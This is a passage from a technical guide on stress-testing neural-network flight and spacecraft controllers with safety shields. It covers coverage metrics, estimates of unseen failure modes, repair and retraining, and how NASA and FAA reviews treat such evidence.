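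Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three or more particular settings together, such as a strong crosswind, a heavy fuel load and a slow actuator. Any three parameters with four levels each have 64 combinations, so a suite of 30 tests misses more than half of them. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite earlier analyses of software fault reports that indicate how many faults tests of each strength find. The table lists those figures alongside the number of tests needed for ten parameters with four levels each.

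| Settings combined | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Software faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | Over 70% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | About 90% |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | Nearly all |

These percentages may not hold for learned controllers. In ordinary software, a fault is often in a branch of the code that a few settings trigger. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every layer, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few of them.

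Even for ordinary software, coverage predicts fault detection much better in some cases than in others. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects. Pairwise coverage soon reached 100 per cent and could no longer distinguish good suites from poor ones. Three-way coverage worked best, explaining 59 per cent of the variation in fault detection on average, but it explained 95 per cent in one scenario for the text-search program grep and only 4 per cent in one for the compression program gzip.

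The choice of levels can also cause the tests to miss a failure. In the running example, if the tester gives Z the levels −4, −2, 2 and 4, the suite can reach full coverage at any strength without producing a failure. The tests also don't cover timing unless the tester makes it a parameter, and Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out an important condition makes the coverage figure misleading.

Combinatorial coverage can also show which conditions a controller's training covered poorly. Lanus and Freeman describe an image classifier that performed worse when trained on pictures of aircraft in Southern California and used in Northern California, but not when trained in the north and used in the south. The northern pictures contained 10 per cent more of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern pictures contained of those found in the north. A flight tester could likewise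 list the pairs of conditions missing from a controller's training and test those first.

### Estimating the share of unseen failures

To estimate failure coverage, the tester needs a sample of failures sorted into failure modes. Clustering does the sorting:

1. Describe each failure by a few numbers, such as the time of failure, the vehicle's state when the shield intervened, and the average disturbance in the preceding seconds.
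2. Scale the numbers so that none dominates because of its units.
3. Group failures whose numbers lie close together.
4. Replay several failures from each cluster, and split or merge clusters according to their causes.

Suppose 40 independently sampled failures fall into several clusters, three of which contain a single failure each. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of failure probability in clusters nobody has seen is

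unseen share = f₁ / n = 3 / 40 = 7.5 per cent

where f₁ is the number of clusters seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. Böhme recounts that Alan Turing developed such estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

To see why it works, imagine setting aside one of the 40 failures and treating it as the next one to arrive. It would belong to a new cluster only if it was the sole member of its cluster, which is true of three in 40. In symbols, if cluster i has a share pᵢ of the failure probability, then

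average of f₁/n = sum of pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

average unseen share = sum of pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The two differ only by one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for the rare clusters that a sample is likely to miss.

If the unseen share is 7.5 per cent, about one failure in 13 will belong to a new cluster. At the running example's failure rate, finding the next new cluster would take about 10 million more flights. If engineers repaired every mode found so far and caused no new failures, roughly 7.5 per cent of the original failure probability would remain.

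The estimate is rough for small samples. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of failures. With 40 failures, this guarantees only that the typical error is below 16 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical error below one percentage point takes 10,000 failures. In the running example, there is a 29 per cent chance that the first five failures all come from late switching. No cluster then has exactly one member, so the estimate is zero even though 22 per cent of the failure probability is unseen.

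The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures. It is 100 per cent if all 40 count as different and zero if they all count as one mode. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning systems in use, treats the choice of categories as a key step. A tester should choose the clustering rule before counting, then repeat the calculation with a finer and a coarser rule.

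Obtaining the failures takes the most effort. The running example needs about 31 million flights to produce 40 independent failures. A controller that fails once in 1,000 flights without its shield produces 40 in about 40,000 flights, but the estimate then describes failures of the controller alone rather than of the controller and shield together.

When no flight has failed, the tester can group flights by behaviour, for example by which limits the shield enforced and in what order. A failure would be a new behaviour, so the probability that the next flight shows a new behaviour is an upper bound on the probability of failure. Böhme uses this argument to estimate the remaining risk in software. If 12 behaviours each appear only once in 2,000 flights, the estimated bound is 0.6 per cent. The zero-failure rule gives a tighter bound of 0.115 per cent, but the 12 behaviours show that the campaign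 is still producing new kinds of flight.

### Why the estimate fails for search results

The Good-Turing estimate requires failures to be independent and each cluster to appear in proportion to its real probability, and failures found by an optimiser meet neither condition. If the tester runs 40 searches for the most likely failure in the running example, all 40 return late switching. No cluster has exactly one member, so the formula estimates the unseen share as zero, when it is actually 22 per cent. The searches all return late switching because they look for the most likely failure, and they would still do so if saturation were twice as probable.

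Research on fuzzing, the automated testing of software with large numbers of generated inputs, shows how large the error can be. Many fuzzers adapt by generating more inputs like those that revealed something new. Böhme tested the estimators on one such fuzzer, running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. He found them reasonably accurate, with a bias that shrank as the runs went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" of adaptive campaigns. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk looks low enough, reducing the true risk to that level may take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. A search for flight failures usually concentrates on its best results even more than a fuzzer does, so testers should expect the same underestimate.

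The formula does work if the tester treats each complete search as one draw. Suppose 40 searches start from independent random points with the same settings, each returns one failure, and three of them each find a cluster that no other search finds. A forty-first search then has about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding a new cluster. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes a similar reading for security, in which the estimate is the probability that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and similar resources finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed. This estimate helps the tester decide whether to continue searching, but it is not a share of failure probability.

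Failures from importance sampling are independent, but the tester has to weight them before estimating any cluster's share.

### Comparing searches and planting faults

Comparing two searches that work differently can help estimate how many failure modes both missed. Suppose one search finds eight modes, the other finds six, and four appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first one's modes. If it also found half of all modes, there are 12 in total. The two lists contain ten different modes, so about two are missing.

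Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and recapturing animals. The calculation assumes that a failure mode found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both searches tend to find the same easy modes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The two searches should therefore use different methods, for the same reason that the proposals compared in the previous section should differ.

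Planted faults give a more direct test. Delaying the shield in a copy of the system, as described earlier, measures one search, but planted faults can also measure the whole campaign. A colleague who does not run the tests plants one fault in each of, say, 20 copies. One fault might reverse a sensor's sign above a certain turn rate, and another might replace the network's command in a narrow band of states. The colleague adjusts each fault until the failures it causes are about as rare as those that worry the team. The testers then run their usual campaign on every copy without knowing which fault it contains.

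If testers find 17 of the 20 faults, their detection rate is about 85 per cent. If they have also found six failure modes in the real system, they would estimate that it has about seven in total. If they find all 20 faults, they can say with 90 per cent confidence that they detect at least 89 per cent of such faults, because a campaign with a lower rate would find all 20 less than one time in ten.

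People tend to plant faults that are easy to imagine, but failures that arise in training may have less obvious triggers. Earlier versions of the network whose failures engineers have already diagnosed make more realistic test cases. Planted faults also expose mistakes outside the search. If one crashes the simulated aircraft while the failure margin stays positive, the definition of failure is wrong.

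### Bounding a whole region at once

No matter how many flights a tester samples, some conditions between them remain untested. Reachability analysis, which computes reachable states step by step as described in the first section, covers these conditions too, but Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues consider such methods impractical for complex spacecraft control. It is easier to check how the network responds to small changes in a single input, but *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that this doesn't account for how errors develop over many steps.

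Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, bounded flights lasting hours and even years. Their method replaces the numbers in a simulation with polynomials:

1. Put the trained network into the equations of motion, so that the starting state alone determines the flight.
2. Write the starting position as the planned one plus an unknown deviation, and simulate the flight with this expression. The outcome, such as the closest approach to a target, is then a polynomial in the deviation.
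3. Estimate the error from leaving out higher powers. If it is too large, cut the box of starting positions in half and repeat for each part. With a fourth-order polynomial, halving the box along one variable makes that variable's error about 32 times smaller.
4. Compute a range that must contain the polynomial's values over each box, widen it by the estimated error, and compare it with the requirement.

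The fourth step is quick but overcautious. For the polynomial 1 + 0.3x − 0.2x², with x between −1 and 1, the method lets each term vary separately by the size of its coefficient, which gives a range from 0.5 to 1.5. The true maximum is about 1.11. If the limit were 1.2, the method would flag this box even though every flight in it is safe. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges.

| | Rendezvous in orbit | Earth to Mars |
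|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 hidden layers of 32 neurons | 5 hidden layers of 64 neurons |
| Deviation in starting position | Up to 55 m and 150 m in two directions | Up to 125,000 km in two directions, 25,000 km in the third |
| Longest flight allowed | 4 hours | 1,336.6 days |
| Requirement | Small combined error in position and speed | At most about 326 m/s relative to Mars on arrival |
| Boxes | 35, of which 5 exceeded the limit | 478 |
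| Result | 92.2% of the starting region assessed as safe | Large areas flagged as unsafe |

In the Mars case, a tiny deviation from the planned start in certain directions put the spacecraft in a flagged box, and Evans and Armellin suggest that the controller is inadequate. The ranges are overcautious, so a tester would want to simulate flights from the flagged boxes before retraining. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) maps such results, with green patches where every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances.

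Such a map can greatly reduce the number of flights the tester has to sample. If the assessment of the safe boxes is right, every failure due to the starting position begins in a flagged box. Suppose one real flight in 1,000 starts in a flagged box. To support an overall failure rate below one in a million, the tester then only has to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of those flights fail. That takes 2,300 flights from the flagged boxes without a failure, instead of 2.3 million.

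The method needs a smooth network, and Evans and Armellin built theirs from sine functions. Many networks use functions with sharp corners, and a switching shield makes the command jump. Evans and Armellin varied only the starting position and did not include gusts or sensor noise. Each extra disturbance enlarges the polynomial. At fourth order, it has 15 terms for two variables and 316,251 for 50.

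The results are also not proofs. Evans and Armellin estimate the error from the omitted powers by fitting a curve to the sizes of the lower ones, and nothing guarantees that the omitted powers follow the curve. This is partly why the method can cover four hours, while the strict tools compared in 2026 settled 20 seconds at most.

### What a coverage statement should report

A useful coverage statement identifies the exact controller and shield, lists what the tester varied and over what ranges, and explains how the tester chose the flights. It gives condition coverage and failure coverage separately, and it names known omissions. For an invented campaign, it might read:

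*Version 12 of the network, with its shield, flew 31 million simulated flights drawn independently from the disturbance model. Forty failed. We grouped them by cause into nine clusters, three of which contained one failure, so we estimate that 7.5 per cent of the failure probability lies in modes we have not seen. That figure could easily be wrong by several percentage points. The same campaign found 17 of 20 planted faults. We did not simulate icing or failures of the navigation computer.*

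Several common statements look impressive but leave out what a reviewer needs.

| Statement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "We found 4,000 failures" | How many causes they have |
| "Pairwise coverage is 100 per cent" | The parameters, their levels, and failures that need three settings |
| "The search found no failures" | Whether it finds planted ones |
| "92 per cent of the region is safe" | How often real flights start in the other 8 per cent |

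The number of simulated hours may be the least informative measure of test coverage. A million hours could be six million ten-minute flights or 100,000 ten-hour flights. If no flight fails, the shorter flights support an upper limit on the failure rate per flight that is 60 times lower. This comparison assumes that the tester drew the disturbances from a realistic model.

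## Repairing the controller and testing it again

In the invented campaign above, 40 failures fell into nine clusters. Engineers need to know what caused each cluster before they change anything, because retraining the network will not fix a fault in the shield or the simulator, and it makes much of the campaign's evidence obsolete.

### From a failed flight to its cause

The tester starts by replaying the flight with its recorded disturbances. If the failure does not recur, the log is probably missing something, such as the timing of messages between computers. The tester then checks whether the real vehicle could reach the flight's starting state and encounter those disturbances.

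The failure should then recur in a more detailed simulator. A single replay is a poor test of this, because slightly different dynamics shift the vehicle's motion relative to every gust, so a real failure may disappear. Running a hundred small variations of the sequence is a fairer test.

Most of the disturbances in a failed flight don't contribute to the failure. To find the ones that do, the tester resets half of them to normal values and reruns the flight. If the flight still fails, those disturbances stay at normal; if it doesn't, the tester restores them and tries a smaller group. If three of the X-43A's 286 quantities caused a failure, finding them would take a few dozen reruns. The simplified flight should break the same limit in the same way; otherwise, the tester may have found a different failure.

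*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) examines TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image and a hand-written controller steers. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55 per cent of about 4,000 simulated runs.

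The testers plotted the failure margin against each condition and found that the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed its own, and that it did badly on clear afternoons. The aircraft's shadow entered the images shortly after noon. When the testers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with true positions and reran the failures. Every run succeeded, so the fault was in the network rather than the steering.

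Similar substitutions work for a learned controller with a shield.

| Change to the replay | If the failure disappears, suspect |
|---|---|
| Smaller time step or more detailed simulator | The simulator |
| True state instead of the estimate | The sensors or the estimator |
| Earlier intervention or a stronger backup | The shield |
| Different commands before the shield acts | The controller |

If no sequence of commands could have saved the flight, the requirement or the permitted conditions need changing.

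The bad command may come long before the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that steps back from the failure until it finds a point from which other commands lead to safety. In one cruise control problem, the algorithm had to check 11 or more steps ahead to find such commands.

Some faults are in neither the network nor the shield. When Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues ran their satellite's software on its processor, they found an error in the calculation of the attitude waypoints. Retraining a network to compensate for such an error would only hide it.

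### Retraining on the failures

Adding the failures to the training data, the obvious repair, can make a controller worse. Fremont and colleagues first trained a new TaxiNet on images that covered the conditions more evenly, which raised its success rate from 55 to 82 per cent of runs. They then trained it further with 20 per cent more images. The success rate rose to 85 per cent when the extra images showed ordinary conditions, stayed at 82 per cent when they came from conditions where a search had found failures, and fell to 73 per cent when they showed the runway intersection.

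Their best version, at 86 per cent, was trained from scratch on a set with more images of the intersection and the start of the runway. It did worse than the earlier versions on the rest of the runway.

*AeroRSI* (2026), a paper on drones that navigate by camera and language instructions, gives a reason for such losses. A network trained only on corrected flights learns their patterns, such as frequent turns, and repeats them in situations that needed no correction. The remedy is to include moments from successful flights in the training data and train the network to preserve its existing behavior in those moments.

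Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured the damage repair can do on an underwater vehicle that has to stay within a certain distance of a pipe. They divided its starting states into 2,000 regions. Simulation found failures in 896 of them, and a verifier proved 141 others safe. Adjusting the network without protecting the safe regions removed the observed failures from 730 regions, but 9 of the 141 no longer passed verification. When the algorithm rejected any adjustment that caused a failure in a protected region, it still repaired 730 regions, and all 141 still passed verification. For the underpowered car on a hill, protection reduced the share of failing regions repaired from 36 to 24 per cent.

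Repeated repair may also never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the cycle of finding failures and retraining ends for some restricted problems, but that it may not end for a more general class.

A local patch avoids much of this trouble. Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command in each, so a patch can change a single cell without changing the others. In the cruise control problem, their patches changed about 8 per cent of the cells, while retraining the same controllers changed 97 per cent. Most flight networks have no such cells, so patching one in effect means making a small addition to the shield.

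### Training against an adversary

Engineers can also train the controller against an adversary from the start, instead of waiting for a search to find its failures. The two are neural networks trained in alternation. The adversary learns disturbances that worsen the controller's performance, then the controller learns to withstand them.

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, did this for a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft following figure-of-eight paths in wind. The adversary altered six aerodynamic coefficients, within limits on size and rate of change taken from flight data. The table compares the resulting controller with a conventional one designed from a model of the aircraft, using values averaged over 1,000 trials.

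| Distance from the path | Random disturbances | Adversarial disturbances | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, mean | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 20% |
| Learned, mean | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 21% |
| Conventional, maximum | 9.90 m | 12.12 m | 22% |
| Learned, maximum | 6.50 m | 8.02 m | 23% |

The learned controller was about twice as accurate on average, but the adversary increased both controllers' errors by about the same proportion. Its advantage is therefore more in accuracy than in resistance to hostile disturbances. Average errors over 1,000 trials are also weak evidence about rare failures.

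In a separate comparison, the better training method depended on the length of training. After 500 rounds, controllers trained against an adversary had a mean error of 4.21 metres, compared with 4.94 metres for those trained on random disturbances. After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers did worse, with a mean error of 5.83 metres compared with 4.76. Marquis and colleagues think the short adversarial runs had not converged.

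Training a controller to withstand an adversary can also make it perform worse in ordinary conditions. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, trained a simulated lunar lander on random disturbances, then let an adversary control an outside force, thrust misalignment, and loss of engine efficiency. The adversary kept to the same limits as the random training but found sequences of disturbances that made the landings much less precise. Further training against the adversary helped under strong disturbances but made landings somewhat less precise under mild ones. The results are preliminary, with 100 simulated landings per scenario and a lander modelled as a single point.

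The loss matters because most flights take place in mild conditions. Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets strong disturbances, and adversarial training cuts the failure rate on those flights from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That prevents nine failures per million flights. If the failure rate in mild conditions rises from one to ten per million, that increase cancels the gain. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues suggest mixing adversarial, random and undisturbed flights throughout training.

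### Changing the shield or limiting the conditions

Some failures are easier to repair in the shield. In the running example, engineers might make the shield switch earlier, so that it switches too late only when Z exceeds 5.5 instead of 4.75. The probability of late switching would fall from 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, leaving the saturated backup controller as almost the only cause of failure. The shield would also intervene more often, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for needless intervention. Lu and colleagues point out that correcting a network's outputs leaves the error inside the network, so the error can return if someone reuses the network elsewhere.

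The remaining option is to leave the system unchanged and forbid flight in the conditions where it fails. Kresse and colleagues tested a controller for docking two spacecraft that failed in 4.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated approaches from a wide circle of starting points. It never failed from a more limited starting region, and the verifier proved it safe there without any change to the controller.

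A flight limit must be based on something the crew or the software can measure, such as forecast wind. Monitoring the controller in flight can also help. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses the network's internal signals to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. In orbit, the prediction began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite exceeded its pointing limit.

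If the tester sets the limits after a campaign to exclude every failure in the sample, the flights left inside them will contain no failures, however unsafe the system is. The zero-failure rule therefore applies only to new flights drawn after the tester has fixed the limits.

### Why retraining voids the earlier statistics

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Retraining changes parameters that affect the network's commands in all conditions, so the new network may fail in some that the old one handled. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) conclude in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* that after retraining "every downstream test must be repeated".

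Rerunning the saved failures is a useful first check, because if the network still fails them, the repair hasn't worked and no further testing is needed. But passing them shows only that the network has learned those cases, so the result can't be used to estimate its failure rate.

Li and colleagues tried to keep old evidence valid by leaving the original network unchanged. For each new kind of failure, they added a separate correction and a rule for when to apply it. They accepted the addition only if every protected successful run replayed exactly as before. This can work because the simulation is deterministic, so a recorded run stays the same if the rule never triggers during it.

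The tests used simulated humanoid robots recovering from pushes. On 192 disturbances withheld from the search, the corrections added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original controller's successes. Rules fitted without regard to past successes would have gained 33 more recoveries, but lost 11 others and stopped eight protected runs from finishing.

A flight tester can use the same reasoning for any local patch. Old flights that never entered the patched region would end the same way, so only the others need rerunning. This saves time during development but does not replace a final test, because the engineers designed the patch after seeing the old flights.

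### How repeated tests let a bad design through

Fresh disturbances for every test do not remove all the risk. Suppose a team tests a version, retrains it if it fails, and tests again until one passes. Each test has a consumer risk of 10 per cent. If no version meets the requirement, the chance that one passes within r rounds is at most

1 − (1 − 0.10)ʳ

For five rounds this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. That figure is a maximum because it assumes that every version is exactly at the limit. The same calculation applies when a team chooses among several versions at once, but the error is harder to notice here because each retraining looks like real progress.

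A stricter test in each round restores the intended risk. If the team plans for five rounds, it can allow a 2 per cent risk in each, which keeps the total below 10 per cent. For a limit of one in a million, the zero-failure rule then requires 3.9 million flights per round instead of 2.3 million. If the team does not know how many rounds it will need, it can allow 5 per cent in the first, 2.5 per cent in the second, and halve the risk in each round after that. The total never exceeds 10 per cent, and each round needs about 0.7 million more flights than the last.

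The stricter test also rejects more good designs. A design that fails once in ten million flights, ten times better than required, passes the 2.3-million-flight test 79 per cent of the time and the 3.9-million-flight test 68 per cent of the time. A test plan that allows a few failures rejects fewer good designs.

Testing every version on the same disturbances is even riskier, because trainers can fit the network to them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for medical software, where new test data are expensive, in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. In their approach, the developer learns only whether a version passed, but even that influences the next version. If developers keep submitting updates after both passes and failures, five rounds can lead to 31 different versions (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and the simplest correction divides the permitted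 risk by 31. Feng and colleagues devised less wasteful corrections, but developers using a flight simulator can usually avoid the problem by drawing new disturbances.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor causes a slower decline. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep", where a series of acceptable-looking changes can end in a strictly inferior model. If each version is allowed to fail 10 per cent more often than the last, the tenth update can fail 2.6 times as often as the original. Testing every version against the same fixed requirement prevents this.

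### Keeping the final test independent

During development, testers and trainers should share everything. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues credit quick exchanges between their developers and testing team with fixing problems before the few chances to test the satellite in orbit. But a network that has been revised many times in response to test results has, in effect, trained on the tests. The final test therefore needs disturbances that the trainers have never seen, chosen by people who did not train the network.

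The Boeing team gave Fremont and colleagues TaxiNet without describing its training images, so the testers did not know where to expect gaps. In a final test, it is more important that the trainers do not know the random seeds or the adversary. Marquis and colleagues compared their training methods using an adversary trained against a separate conventional controller, so none of the learned controllers had been trained against it. That made the comparison fair, but an adversary trained against the finished network would probably find worse disturbances, so a campaign can use both kinds of adversary.

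Testing the network on new draws from the same disturbance model shows whether it has merely learned particular sequences. The testing team should also hold back a few kinds of disturbance from training, such as one type of sensor fault, to see how the network handles kinds it has not trained on. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues held back disturbances larger than any used in training.

Before the final test, the team freezes the network, the shield's thresholds, the software and the processor settings, and records which versions it is testing. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), for example, offline tuning of a spacecraft controller ended before 1,000 simulated flights began. If the frozen system fails its final test, the trainers may study the failures, but those disturbances become development data. The next version must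 be tested on new disturbances, and it has to pass at the smaller risk set aside for that round.

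## What flight-readiness reviews and airworthiness rules require

After a controller passes its final test, the team still needs permission to fly it from reviewers, most of whom did not run the simulations. The rules these reviewers apply were mostly written for software that engineers code line by line. A stress-test campaign provides good evidence on some of the reviewers' questions and very little on others.

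### NASA's flight readiness review

NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's systems engineering rules, lists ten conditions for holding a flight readiness review and thirteen for passing it. Many concern matters outside any simulation, such as ground staff and radio licences. Before the meeting, the team must have resolved the failures from earlier tests, built the fixes or workarounds into the system, and updated its list of single points of failure. To pass, the team needs certification that the flight can proceed with acceptable risk, and the reviewers must have examined every open item and waiver.

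None of the thirteen conditions is a failure probability. A failure probability bound of one in a million is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting them, and the reviewers have to decide how much weight to give it. Individual programmes can add their own numerical requirements. Johnson and White worked on sampling plans because engineers on Constellation, the programme that included Ares I, had to verify probabilistic requirements.

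Every failure a search finds needs a resolution at the review. The invented campaign described earlier, with 40 failures in nine clusters, would produce nine entries, each with a cause and either a tested repair or a reason to fly without one. The estimated 7.5 per cent of failure probability in unseen modes has no entry, because nobody can describe those failures. The team should list it as a separate risk, or the reviewers may close all nine entries and assume that no risk remains.

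Who accepts the remaining risk depends on the review. Under NASA's rules, programme or project leaders accept it before a major test, and the programme or project manager does so when the system is declared ready for operation. The conditions for the flight readiness review state only that the risk must be acceptable. NASA's project management rules are stricter when people are in danger. A technical authority outside the project's chain of command must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will bear it or their representatives must consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. The tester has none of these roles, so the test report must include enough information for the people who do have them to disagree with the tester.

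If a spacecraft launches under a conventional controller and switches to a learned one in orbit, the critical event readiness review may matter more than the launch review. The critical event review checks whether the team has finished testing the event and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, another review compares the spacecraft's performance with predictions. Testers can prepare for it by recording the simulator's predictions before the flight, including the range of failure margins and the number of shield interventions.

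Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* that the likelihood of a safe and successful mission can be demonstrated only over many equivalent missions. For a single mission, they recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. The case must show that the mission stays within a "risk posture", the levels of risk that the NASA organisation acquiring the mission has agreed to tolerate.

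Stress test results can serve as evidence in such a case. For example, the case might claim that the shield prevents collisions and support this with two separate arguments, a Monte Carlo bound and a mathematical proof. If both use the same thruster model, one wrong number in it can invalidate both. The guidance is not a requirement, but it gives testers a better format than a list of passed tests because reviewers can see which claims depend on each piece of evidence.

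### How NASA judges a simulation

NASA developed its simulation standard in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry in 2003. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. According to the accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026), a project has to follow the standard only if its own directives cite it, although NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions.

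How strictly a project should apply the standard depends on two judgements: how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be, and how much the decision depends on the simulation. If a failure could destroy the vehicle and simulation is the only evidence, the project is a clear candidate for applying every requirement, and remains one until there are some test data from the real vehicle in its real environment. If the worst consequence is major but repairable damage and other evidence counts as much as the simulation, managers and the technical authority can decide how much of the standard to apply.

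The standard grades eleven factors from 0, meaning insufficient evidence, to 4. Five describe how engineers built the simulation, and six describe how they used it. The table lists the factors that a stress-test campaign affects most, with the usual obstacle to a high grade for each.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The concept of the model suits the problem | Every output agrees with the real system across its full operating range | The vehicle has not flown |
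| Source of the inputs | Informal records for some inputs | All inputs traced to the real system, with acceptable uncertainty | Guesses in the disturbance model |
| Uncertainty | Sources identified and described in words | Statistical analysis that includes all known sources | Errors in the simulator's physics |
| Robustness | Sensitivities estimated in words | Sensitivities known for most quantities | Abrupt changes in the network's commands |
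| Suitability for this use | Right type of model, but a new use | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses | Searches that leave the validated range |

NASA warns against combining the grades. A campaign of 31 million flights might get a 4 for uncertainty while its simulator gets a 1 for validation, and an average of 2.5 would hide the weak validation. NASA also sets no minimum grade. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports where it falls short, so readers can learn little about a simulation's quality from a statement that it "complies with the standard".

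If engineers use a simulation outside the range in which they validated it, they must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences. This requirement is particularly awkward for stress testing because a worst-case search is meant to explore conditions outside that range. In the running example, failures begin at Z = 4.75 and Z = −5.0, while 100 validation flights would rarely include a value beyond 3.5. Almost every failure the campaign finds would therefore carry the warning. The warnings would be accurate, and they give the team a reason to use some of its hardware tests on the conditions the search identified.

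Decision-makers must also receive an estimate of the uncertainty, or a plain statement that none is available. NASA requires the report to include the assessed levels, the findings of technical reviews and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulation. It recommends including dissenting technical opinions.

The 2026 handbook extends this approach to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, including the surrogates described earlier. NASA notes that a surrogate has every limitation of the simulation it is based on, plus its own. Engineers should test it on data not used in training. They should also check that the training data included abnormal conditions and enough noise for the model to handle noisy inputs. A learned controller issues commands instead of predicting a system's response, so it falls mainly under the software rules.

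### NASA's rules for safety-critical software

NASA classifies software as safety-critical if a hazard analysis connects it to a hazard in any of five ways, including contributing to a hazardous condition, preventing one, or correcting one. A safety shield meets this definition because its purpose is to prevent hazards.

A shield that blocks dangerous commands is a weak reason to call the network non-critical if the network's bad commands create the need for a rescue, because the network then contributes to the hazard. The shield would also have to work whatever the network does, and the processor tests described earlier cast doubt on that for at least one type of shield.

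NASA's design rules for such software correspond closely to the failure modes in the running example. The software must respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazard, which the shield fails to do when Z exceeds 4.75. It must be able to put the system into a safe state, which the saturated backup controller cannot do when Z falls below −5.0. No single software event may start an identified hazard, so a network should not be able to cause one with a single bad command. The rules set no permitted failure rate, so a team that knows its shield will be late once in a million flights has to repair it or ask someone with authority to accept the exception.

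NASA also requires complete test coverage of safety-critical code under modified condition/decision coverage. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a shield takes over when the aircraft is low, descending fast and not landing, four tests are enough. In one test all three conditions are true, and in each of the others just one is false, a different one each time. A technical authority must approve any coverage below 100 per cent.

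Engineers can meet the code coverage criterion for a neural network without learning much about it. The network's code is mostly multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input, so a single simulated step executes nearly all of it. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* says that traditional code coverage does not apply and asks projects to show that each component of the network affects its outputs. Engineers could switch off the nodes one at a time and check that the commands change. This test would find unused parts of the network but would not show that the rest produces safe commands.

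The same guidance recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and controls for the risks. NASA states that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for such roles. The guidance does not forbid using AI in them, but the project must justify doing so and explain whether anything checks the AI's actions before they take effect. Tests should follow the scenarios in the hazard analysis. Acceptance thresholds may be probabilistic, so results from a Monte Carlo campaign can count as evidence.

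The hazard analysis and the stress test should inform each other. NASA's software assurance and safety standard (2022) includes a list of considerations for finding software causes of hazards and requirements for independent verification. Engineers working through such a list may think of icing, which the simulator omits, while the stress test may find a hazardous sequence of moderate gusts that nobody thought to list.

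### Civil airworthiness and the one-in-a-billion target

In their guidance for large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, classify failure conditions by their consequences and set a maximum average probability for each class. The class also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software involved.

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Code coverage |
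|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every decision |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | About 10⁻³ | D | None |

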